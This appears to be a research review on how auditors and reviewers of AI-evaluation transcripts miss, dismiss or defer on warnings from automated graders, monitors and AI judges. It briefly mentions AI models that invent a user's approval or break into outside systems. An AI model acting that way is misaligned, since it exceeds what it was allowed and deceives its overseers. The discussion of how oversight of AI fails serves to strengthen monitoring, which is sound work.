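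A competing explanation is that beginners tend to defer to software while experienced auditors tend to distrust it. Much of the evidence for deference comes from beginners, while the auditors who discounted AI had four to seven years' experience on average. According to Sutton and colleagues, experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) also found that most people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from humans, but experienced professionals did not. If this explanation is right, a team of experienced reviewers would be at less risk from a falsely reassuring result than the shared-motive explanation implies.

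Studies of generative AI have so far added little evidence on this question. In one experiment, *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about a problem when they had a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. This result is a counterexample to the idea that AI tools lead people to pursue fewer problems. It could still fit the proposed motive if the chatbot made speaking up less awkward.

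In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether automating part of an audit reduces auditors' motivation and so worsens their judgment on a later task. They predict that it will, but have not yet reported results.

Surveys can't settle whether auditors defer to their software or distrust it, because people who say they worry about errors may still accept a convenient result at the end of a long day. In a survey by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland, reported by The Accountant, 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI might produce incorrect output or support flawed decisions.

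### What this predicts for a safety reviewer

Suppose a grader finds nothing serious two days before a model's release. The product team is waiting, and the reviewer had planned to read 5,000 of the transcripts that the grader passed. If people accept results that let them finish, the reviewer will probably read fewer. In the previous section's example, stopping at 1,000 transcripts would cut the chance of noticing at least one missed failure from 46% to 11%. Koreff and Perreault's results suggest that the temptation to stop early will be greater if the developer has promoted the grader as state of the art and a manager has complained that earlier reviews were too cautious.

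Suppose the grader flags several sessions as cases where the model invented a user's approval. The product team replies with an orderly analysis attributing all of them to a known fault in the test environment. This resembles the version of the bank case in which managers applied market data uniformly, where auditors discounted AI evidence most. The predicted mistake is accepting the team's account without opening the sessions. In the same example, if reviewers explained away 20 of the grader's 80 correct flags, missed failures would double from 20 to 40.

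The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. As predicted, its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, but the company did not simply accept Mythos 5.1's better audit scores when it rated the model's risk.

Safety reviewers may also differ from the auditors in these experiments. They work with language models every day and are less likely to feel that AI threatens their skills. That familiarity should make them rely more on a grader, so excessive deference would be the greater risk. A later section covers experiments in which people judge AI output themselves.

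A developer can guard against both mistakes without knowing which explanation is right. Before anyone sees the grader's results, it can set how many passed transcripts people will read, so that a clean result doesn't lead them to read fewer. It can also require anyone who dismisses a flag to cite evidence from the transcript, and have the grader quote the passages that prompted each flag so that reviewers can check them. Reviewers can keep their skills by judging some transcripts before they see the grader's scores.

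## Do reviewers follow up on the warnings a tool gives?

Auditors often don't follow up on warnings from their tools. In one experiment, charts showed a sign of possible fraud, but only 26% of the auditors who had received the charts from a colleague wanted to do more testing, compared with 54% of those who had helped to develop them. Auditors also follow up less when a tool raises many false alarms, and their supervisors tend to give them less credit for investigations that find nothing.

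In a safety evaluation, reviewers' follow-up can matter as much as the grader's quality. If a grader flags 80 of 100 real failures and reviewers properly investigate half of those flags, the evaluation catches 40. Improving the grader until it flags 90 would raise the total to 45, while getting reviewers to investigate 60% of the original 80 flags would raise it to 48.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

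Mark Nelson's 2009 model of professional skepticism, which many later studies use, separates *skeptical judgment* from *skeptical action*. Auditors show skeptical judgment when they recognize that something may be wrong, and take skeptical action when they act on it, such as by running another test or telling a manager. In Nelson's model, both depend on the evidence and on the auditor's knowledge, traits and incentives.

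Missing a red flag and choosing not to pursue one call for different remedies. A clearer chart may help an auditor who hasn't noticed the red flag, but it won't help one who has noticed it and decided it isn't worth pursuing. Nolder and Kadous (2018) write in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* that inspectors around the world often name a lack of skepticism as a root cause of deficient audits. That diagnosis covers both kinds of auditor.

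Researchers often measure the trait part of the model with a questionnaire that Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Its 30 statements cover six traits: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, a search for knowledge, an understanding of other people's motives, self-esteem and autonomy. The score measures a general disposition, so someone with a high score may still ignore a red flag when a deadline is close.

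Hurtt's skepticism scale has had mixed success in predicting how auditors treat skepticism in others. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer had 127 audit supervisors rate a junior who had investigated a red flag and found nothing wrong. The supervisors' scores on the scale did not predict their ratings. A later study, described by NC State, found that supervisors who were better at suspending judgment were more likely to reward appropriate skepticism. Suspending judgment is one of the six traits the scale measures, so that trait may matter here even if the total score doesn't.

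### Tests that someone else built

Auditors often investigate warnings from tests they did not help build. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) report that practitioners told them a central team often runs the first tests on a full population and passes the anomalies to the auditors on the job. AI evaluation is similar when one team writes a grader and another reads the transcripts it flags.

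The researchers tested whether this arrangement affects follow-up by giving a case to 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who had four and a half years' experience on average. The auditors judged whether the reported sales of a sporting goods business were plausible. Most of them received five charts, four of which supported the sales figure. The fifth showed that sales had grown while measures such as the numbers of customers and employees had fallen sharply, which may mean that a company is inventing some of its sales.

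The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to three groups. The first group helped develop the charts. They wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, read that they had spent 20 hours on the work, and drew one of the four unremarkable charts themselves. The second group read only that a colleague called Sam had developed the charts. The third group read the same and also received a memo from Sam listing the data sources, the charts and the hours spent. All the groups then worked with the same five finished charts. They also read that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was near.

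| Group | Auditors | Wanted more testing | Pursued or reported the red flag | Named the red flag when asked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% |

The gap between 54% and 26% is the main result, and it is statistically significant. But almost half of the developers didn't ask for more testing, and the share who pursued the red flag was lower than 54%. NC State's release on the version published in 2025 says that 54% of the developers wanted more work and went to their boss or the company's management, but the detailed results in the working paper show that these were separate measures. Of the 19 developers who wanted more testing, only about seven planned to test the conflicting figures or ask management about them. In all, 37% of the developers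 did something about the red flag, including those who would have told their audit manager. The figure for inheritors was 21%, and the gap is only weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

The memo's effect also depends on the measure. It raised the share of auditors who pursued or reported the red flag from 21% to 47%. The increase in requests for more testing, from 26% to 34%, could easily be due to chance, although in the release Joe Brazel, one of the researchers, calls it a substantial improvement. Perhaps the memo made auditors more willing to mention the problem but not to spend time on it.

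Li and colleagues conclude that inheriting affected what auditors did about the red flag rather than whether they noticed it, because the groups did not differ significantly in noticing it. But fewer than half of each group named the red flag when asked whether they had seen anything inconsistent. Some of the others had probably noticed it and forgotten, since more developers pursued it than later named it. Even so, many of the auditors who did nothing had probably never noticed it. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference in noticing, such as the one between 29% and 46%.

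### Is ownership the cause?

Li and colleagues attribute the result to *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is one's own. People who feel that a test is theirs may feel responsible for its findings. According to the theory, this feeling can come from controlling something, knowing it closely, or putting time and effort into it. An auditor who inherits a test may have done none of these, and a memo can only help with knowing the test.

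After the task, the auditors rated how much they felt they "owned" the charts on a scale from 0 to 10. Developers averaged 4.7 and inheritors 3.6, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied the effect of developing the charts on ownership (0.72) by the link between ownership and wanting more testing (0.22), which gave 0.16, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.38. The interval excludes zero, so the data are consistent with ownership being part of the explanation.

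This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The researchers assigned auditors to the groups at random, but they only measured ownership, and did so after the auditors had made their decisions. Asking for more work might have made an auditor feel more attached to the charts.

The memo results fit the theory less well. The memo increased reports of the red flag but did not increase ownership overall. Li and colleagues then divided the auditors by their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Among higher scorers, 55% of those with the memo pursued or reported the red flag, compared with 11% of those without it. Among the others, the figures were 38% and 33%. The researchers suggest that empathetic auditors came to share Sam's sense of ownership. This is possible, but the groups were small, and another group explicitly told to imagine being in Sam's position did no better than those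 who only read the memo.

A simpler explanation is that auditors learned from the memo what to look at. The memo listed a chart comparing sales growth with non-financial measures, which was the chart with the red flag. Auditors who inherited the charts without a memo did not see this list before opening them, which could explain why the memo group named the red flag most often. The explanation fits the developers' results less well, because they read the same list but named the red flag about as rarely as the auditors without a memo.

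A fourth group of 34 auditors had the underlying figures but no charts, and 53% of them pursued or reported the red flag, compared with 21% of those who inherited charts. This is the most worrying comparison for anyone who provides reviewers with a tool, because it suggests that receiving someone else's summary may have led auditors to follow up less than they would have with no summary. The group without charts also spent 42% more time than the developers examining the information and opened the raw data 73% more often.

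More experience with such tools may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that inheriting the charts reduced follow-up only among auditors who had more experience with data visualizations.

### When most warnings are false alarms

Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey* reviews the research and identifies five sources of difficulty for skeptical auditors: the anomalies that a tool flags, the data, the auditors' mindsets, their attitudes to the tool, and the people they work with. A common problem with anomalies is that most have innocent explanations.

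In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) had practicing auditors respond to red flags from an analytic tool. They varied how often the flags were false alarms and whether the auditors received consistent rewards for skepticism. Auditors were less skeptical when the rate of false alarms was higher. Consistent rewards made them more skeptical at the lower rate but had no such effect at the higher one, where further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

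Comparing a higher false-alarm rate with a lower one can show that false alarms discourage follow-up, but not the rate at which auditors stop paying attention. That rate probably depends on how long each investigation takes and how serious a real problem would be.

Evaluators who want to apply this result need to know which rate a developer is reporting. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, a developer could truthfully report a false positive rate of 1%, the share of acceptable transcripts that the grader flags. But the grader's precision is only 7.4%, so about 93% of the flags reviewers see are false alarms.

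Reviewers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a queue. Someone who opens 20 of the flagged transcripts at random has about a 21% chance of finding no real failures. If five reviewers each open 20, one of them will typically see only false alarms and may decide the grader is useless. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be correct on about 93% of them but miss all 80 failures in the queue.

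Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to produce fewer false alarms. This usually means that the tool also misses more real problems. Suppose the developer makes the grader stricter, so that it flags only 60 of the 100 failures but also only 0.2% of the acceptable transcripts:

| | Original grader | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 200 |
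| Precision | 7.4% | 23% |
| Failures caught if reviewers pursue half of the correct flags | 40 | 30 |
| Failures caught if reviewers pursue 90% of them | 72 | 54 |

If reviewers pursue the same share of correct flags in both cases, they catch fewer failures with the stricter grader. They catch more only if the shorter queue raises that share by more than a third, for example from 50% to over 67%. The experiment with auditors suggests that the share would rise, but gives no reason to assume that it would rise that much for people reading transcripts. A developer could measure the increase by trying both settings on transcripts whose failures it already knows.

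A long queue of flagged transcripts can still be worth reading. At ten minutes each, people would need about 180 hours to read all 1,079, or a little over two hours for each real failure. That is little time to spend to find out that a model breaks into outside systems. But the developer benefits most, while the reviewer has to account for the time spent on 12 or 13 false alarms for every real failure.

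### Supervisors who penalize fruitless investigations

Auditors face the same conflict. An auditor who investigates a red flag may go over budget and annoy the client, and usually finds an innocent explanation. In 2016, Brazel and three colleagues reported that supervisors rate an auditor who finds no misstatement lower than one who does the same investigation and finds one. This is an *outcome effect*, in which the evaluator judges a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time.

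In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 senior auditors, all of whom had evaluated junior staff before. The seniors rated a junior who had noticed that a division's revenue was up 7% while its workforce and production space were each down about 20%. The junior investigated and went well over budget. The division had moved some operations overseas, which explained the mismatch. Half of the seniors read that the revenue figure was correct, and half read that the overseas operation had been recording revenue too early.

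On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant that the junior had met expectations, the average rating was 3.26 if the investigation found a misstatement and 1.65 if it didn't. The comparable figures in the original study were 3.18 and 1.69.

The researchers' word "penalize" can fit even a rating that is above expectations, because audit firms often rank staff against colleagues at the same level, so a lower rating can affect someone's pay and promotion. None of the supervisors in the experiment rated someone who had ignored the red flag and finished on budget, which is the comparison that matters most to a junior deciding whether to investigate. If that person would have received a 1, investigating would still be the better choice, but if the rating would have been 2.5, investigating would be better only when the chance of finding a misstatement was above about 53%.

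Attempts to remove the effect have failed. In the original study, the effect changed little when the junior had consulted the supervisor beforehand or when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. In the 2019 study, some supervisors saw a note in the budget file that explained the red flag and cited the auditing standards that called for more work. The note may have made supervisors more likely to see the extra hours as a normal cost instead of lost time, but it didn't improve the rating when the junior had found nothing. The average was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it.

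### Rewards that backfire

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer ran three experiments to test whether rewarding fruitless investigations would help if supervisors discourage them. The first had an unexpected result.

In the first experiment, 112 senior auditors read that, earlier in the same audit, they had questioned some of the client's accounting assumptions, gone over budget, caused friction and found nothing wrong. Half read that their manager had rated this work as exceeding expectations. The other half read that it had met expectations, a rating auditors don't regard as a reward. They all then checked a sales figure that had grown by 9% while non-financial measures had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version.

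Among auditors who hadn't received a reward, 35% wanted more work done in the version with the 1% fall, compared with 70% in the version with the 41% fall. Among rewarded auditors, the share barely changed with the size of the discrepancy and was 44% in the most severe case. Rewarded auditors were also less likely to tell their manager about the severe discrepancy (53% compared with 79%). Their ratings of the inconsistency rose with its size, so they had noticed it but were less likely to act on it.

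Each version had only about 18 people, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Across all versions, the two groups asked for more work about equally often, which means the reward mainly made auditors less responsive to severe red flags.

The researchers' explanation is that auditors who received the reward chose to stop because they felt they had been lucky once and had more to lose than to gain from another investigation. These auditors thought such a rating would place them higher among their peers, and those who thought so were less likely to ask for more work. The rewarded auditors also expected their manager to rate their next task less generously than they rated it themselves.

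*Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors*, a 2021 article on the published study, describes the other two experiments. In the second, the reward backfired again among 36 professional auditors but increased follow-up among 52 graduate students in accounting. The article reports that the students weren't surprised by the reward. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job not to expect one. The comparison supports this, although students also differ from auditors in other ways, such as having no standing in a firm to protect.

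In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported skepticism, even when no problem was found. This increased follow-up more than a single reward did. The abstract of NC State (2021) presents the result as evidence about auditors, but it comes from students, who had already responded well to a single reward.

Evidence from professionals offers some support too. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that consistent rewards worked on practicing auditors when false alarms were less common. In the first reward experiment, auditors whose managers had a history of rewarding appropriate but fruitless investigations were also more motivated to be skeptical. Among auditors who received no reward in the experiment, those with such managers rated their motivation at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the rest. Auditors weren't randomly assigned to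 these managers, so skeptical auditors may have sought them out.

Supervisors seem to treat juniors the way their own bosses treat them. In the survey of 127 supervisors, those who expected their boss to approve of a fruitless investigation rated the junior higher, as did those used to consulting their boss. Telling supervisors to reward skepticism may therefore have little effect if their own bosses care only about the schedule.

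### A specific clue to look for

Auditors may also learn to overlook signs of fraud without deciding to. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) argue that auditors suffer more from making a false accusation than from most frauds they miss, so over the years they develop a habit of explaining red flags away while believing they are being objective.

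The researchers tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged four excerpts from calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions. The excerpts came from ten companies, five of which later had to correct their accounts in connection with fraud, an investigation or a lawsuit. The auditors knew that half of the companies in the set were fraudulent. The researchers also told some auditors that people who deceive often feel negative emotion because they know their words are untrue, and that this emotion can be a sign of deception.

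*Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* (Ciciora, 2017) reports that the instruction raised auditors' accuracy in spotting fraud from 43% to 70%. Instructed auditors were also better at picking out the sentences related to the fraud, which would help them decide what to test next. Both groups did better than chance on the honest companies, so the instruction did not simply make auditors judge every company fraudulent. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because there were only 124 judgments and about half concerned fraudulent companies.

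The same instruction did not help students, who performed no better than chance, according to Mark Peecher, one of the researchers. Peecher thinks people need experience and ability for the instruction to work. If he is right, it removed a habit that had stopped experienced auditors from using their knowledge, which students did not yet have. Hobson and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people become better at recognizing emotions in middle age.

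The experiment measured only the auditors' judgment. They didn't have to confront a chief executive or exceed a budget, so it is unclear how many would have acted on their suspicions. Fraud was also far more common in the experiment than in real audits. A prompt that makes people more suspicious would produce many more false alarms if only one company in a hundred were fraudulent.

### What could evaluation teams do?

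Reviewers of AI transcripts face most of the conditions that reduced follow-up among auditors. They often inherit a grader from another team or from the evaluation of an earlier model, and the people who wrote its rubric may have moved on. Most of the grader's flags may be false alarms, and reviewers have a deadline before a release. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments. Such conditions may have influenced them, but the company has not published enough about those decisions to tell.

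Researchers have tested several remedies on auditors or accounting students, but these experiments didn't include people who review AI transcripts, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Remedy | Who tested it | Possible version for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Help to develop the test | Auditors | Reviewers write part of the rubric and try it on sample transcripts |
| Memo on how the test was built | Auditors | A page on what the grader covers, how the team checked it and what it is known to miss |
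| Consistent rewards | Auditors and students | Managers judge reviewers by their reasoning, whether or not they find a failure |
| Specific clue | Very experienced auditors | A concrete sign to look for, such as an approval that the user never gave |
| Fewer false alarms | Auditors | A stricter grader, or a second check that puts the most credible flags first |

A memo is probably the easiest of these to try, and an AI developer could write a more useful one than Sam's. Sam's memo listed the charts and the hours spent on them but did not explain what a red flag would look like or where the charts might mislead. A memo for a grader could include a few examples each of correct flags, false alarms and misses. It is an open question whether this would work better than the version Li and colleagues tested.

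Reviewers who feel that a grader is theirs because they helped build it might follow up its flags more diligently but be slower to suspect that it has missed something. Li and colleagues tested only what happens when a tool raises a warning that deserves follow-up, not whether people who helped build a tool are more likely to trust it when it finds nothing. A developer could reduce this risk by having the people who wrote the rubric investigate flagged transcripts while others read the ones that passed.

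Rewards are harder to copy than a memo. A single bonus for a careful investigation that found nothing could have the same effect as the single reward in the first experiment, if the reviewer sees it as luck. A team leader would have to reward such work regularly, and the evidence from Barr-Pulliam and colleagues suggests reducing false alarms first. Rewarding reviewers for the number of failures they find would repeat the outcome effect, and rewarding them for the number of flags they investigate could encourage them to open many transcripts without reading any properly.

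Two other measures seem sensible but have even less evidence behind them. Developers could require reviewers to write a reason for each flag they dismiss, as the previous section suggested. The budget note in the 2019 experiment instead explained why an auditor had investigated, and was meant to change the supervisor's rating, so its failure doesn't show whether written reasons would change a reviewer's own decisions. Developers could also give severe flags, such as possible break-ins, to a separate reviewer whose budget assumes that most investigations will find nothing. This follows from what auditors did when they feared going over budget, but it hasn't been tested even in auditing.

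An AI developer could run these tests more easily than an audit firm. It has thousands of transcripts, can send the same flagged transcript to several reviewers, and can record whether each reviewer opened the file, how long they spent on it and whether they reported a problem. If it gave a memo about the grader to a random half of its reviewers, it could measure noticing and acting separately within weeks. To test whether the memo also affects reviewers' trust in clean results, it would need to include transcripts that the grader had passed despite real failures.

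## Do people find errors in work that has already been passed?

People who review finished work often miss half of the errors in it, and knowing the first verdict tends to make them miss more. In a 2026 experiment on safety tasks, groups of three unaided people correctly judged 37% of the items that an AI model had got wrong, compared with 21% for groups who saw the model's suggestions.

When people review transcripts that the grader has passed, the share of its mistakes they correct matters more than their overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can rise even as they correct fewer of those mistakes.

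### Planted errors in audit files

Researchers measure how well auditors review each other's work by planting errors in working papers and counting how many the reviewers find. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) surveys these experiments and reports that reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings.

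A *mechanical* error is a wrong calculation or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A *conceptual* error is a misapplied test, or a misread result that should have led to more work. In 1994, Robert Ramsay found that senior auditors were better at spotting mechanical errors and managers were better at spotting conceptual ones. Later research found the same pattern one rank down, with junior staff better than senior auditors at spotting mechanical errors.

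Reviewing AI transcripts involves both mostly mechanical checks, such as whether a user approved an operation, and judgments, such as whether guessing a password counts as a failure. If the audit pattern carries over, the most experienced person on a team may not be the best at checking quotations.

Dividing the work by type of error can make reviewers less accurate. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997), 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of audit workpapers. The two ranks together found more errors than either did alone, but reviewers told to concentrate on one kind of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for every kind.

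Two reviewers who each find half of the errors, independently of each other, will together find three-quarters, but real teams can find fewer errors than independent reviewers would. *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) compared real teams with "nominal teams", formed by pooling the errors that seniors and managers found when working alone. The nominal teams found more mechanical errors and about as many conceptual errors. Perhaps managers check the arithmetic less carefully when they know that a senior has already checked it.

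These results held only when auditors worked in the industry they specialized in. They were poor at finding errors in other industries, where real teams did worse than nominal ones on both kinds of error. Gold and colleagues report that specialists found 75% of the common errors in their own industry, but that detection fell below 50% in somewhat more realistic settings. A reviewer who is good at reading customer-service chats may likewise do badly with transcripts of cyberattacks.

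*The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* (Carrasco, 2016) reports an experiment in which accounting students who had prepared similar papers found more of the planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed papers. They also did better with a high-ranking auditor in the room. NC State University (2024) describes an experiment in which reviewers who treated the review as a chance to coach the preparer found more planted errors. Reviewers coached more when they were likely to work with the preparer again, and less when the preparer belonged to an office abroad.

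Reviewers don't seem to know how much they miss. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that they were overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers. This was equally true of staff and senior auditors, and of both kinds of error studied, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a file is free of errors.

Someone may still notice an error after the review, for instance while tidying the file for storage. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at German firms whether they would report such an error. They were more willing to if their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than if it blamed people for them. In offices that assigned blame, they were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

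### What reviewers already know about the work

An audit reviewer usually reads the preparer's reasons along with the conclusion. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three ways of writing those reasons. A supporting memo argues for the conclusion, a balanced memo gives the evidence on both sides, and a component memo takes the parts of the question one at a time. The auditors in the study worked on a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud. They assessed the company's control environment, which is the general conditions in which its checks against error and fraud operate.

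The type of memo auditors wrote affected their own judgments, so a reviewer who relies on the memo may start from a conclusion that its format helped to produce. Developers also choose the format of a grader's output, which can present the case for one verdict, list evidence for and against, or report on each point of the rubric separately.

Knowing who did the work can also sway reviewers. *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* (Tan and Jamal, 2001) tested this on real teams of managers and seniors. Managers whom their firm considered average rated a well-regarded senior's memo higher when they knew who had written it, but managers considered outstanding did not.

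Even irrelevant opinions can pass from preparer to reviewer. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned what the preparer thought of the controller, who runs the client's accounting. Some read that the controller was "extremely pleasant", others "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending". These descriptions could lead to widely different recommendations.

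Auditors' judgments also depend on when they learn a superior's view. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, had auditors judge whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before looking at the evidence rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with that view than did auditors who learned it later, and their conclusions were closer to it. Since the partner's view had changed how they read the evidence, rereading the evidence might not have corrected any resulting mistake.

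### When an aid stays silent

When an automated grader passes a transcript, the reviewer gets no warning of a problem. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid gives no warning. Students in a simulated flight task had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that announced the events, while others had only the gauges.

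In one experiment, students monitored gauges, some with the help of an automated aid that was very reliable but failed to announce a few events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed only 3%. The gauges showed the events clearly to both groups, so the students with the aid missed them because they had stopped watching closely. They also made the mistake of following the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

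The students had to divide their attention between several tasks, while a person reading one transcript does not. But the unannounced events were easy to see, and a failure that a grader misses may also be hard for a person to spot.

### People checking an AI's answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who knew that an AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and few participants knew much about the subjects.

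In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the discussion.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI's direct answers. The discussions multiplied the odds that people gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right, and more than doubled them when it was wrong. People reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the discussion. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

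Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It also made them move less toward the AI's answer in general. The comparison of cases where the AI was wrong was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

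| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | About half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| Also had the research questions | About half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI help | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions did not help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. Online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including people who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

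The ten people without AI help did as well on average as the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, and the best two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106. Ten is a small group, and they were not part of the randomized comparison. But scores in the other groups varied little, as one would expect if most people largely followed the AI, which scored 75% on its own.

### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

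Some kinds of help are safer than others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's output help people check facts. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

The AI fact-checker assessed each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes for these sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

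The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Only search results with quotations from web pages significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence scored 79%, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence scored 64% and unaided raters scored 62%, so the evidence did not reduce accuracy.

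Raters who saw the quotations, the AI's reasoning and its verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead. Adding a confidence score didn't solve the problem. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, whereas Recchia and colleagues found that it helped when the AI was wrong.

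Combining the fact-checker with a majority vote of people who had the evidence brought accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Seeing the fact-checker's full output, including the verdict and confidence, made people in that round less accurate than having no help.

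*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to tasks closer to safety evaluation, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and tested two forms of AI help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about.

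The table shows the accuracy of majority votes among three people. The figures for items the AI got right follow from the paper's other results.

| Help | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sonnet as the comparison) | 37% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 21% | 84% | 61.7% |
| None (Gemini as the comparison) | 36% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Steps filled in by Gemini | 22% | 89% | 64.5% |

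People who had Gemini's help corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors, though a developer who looked only at the last column might conclude that the help was worth having. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 85% with Gemini's steps.

Showing several possible answers did little to prevent this. On a test of deception, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but the right one was also on the list, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps its wrong answers came with more convincing reasons.

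The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different forms of help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The drop could still matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 transcripts from the earlier example, in which 20 of the 98,921 passed transcripts were misses. If they recognize 37% of the misses they read, they have a 31% chance of noticing at least one. If they recognize 21%, the chance falls to 19%.

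### AI judges that hear a verdict first

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by having a second AI check the first one's verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can resist a false verdict when they can check it. The judges could read another agent's full transcript and inspect its work with tools, for example by running code or querying a database.

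Each judge first assessed about 980 runs without any hint. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The table covers only the cases where the judge was right at first, so the verdict in the note was always wrong.

| Judge | Originally correct | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
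| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, and the note affected it the most. Newer models may be less affected, but these results give no reason to assume that more capable judges will be more independent.

In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge, given an expert's false note that the agent had failed, counted the records, confirmed that all 200 were there, and then deferred to the expert. A panel of AI models compared the judges' work with and without the note and attributed 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals to this kind of deference. The two Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, so telling them to look harder might not help.

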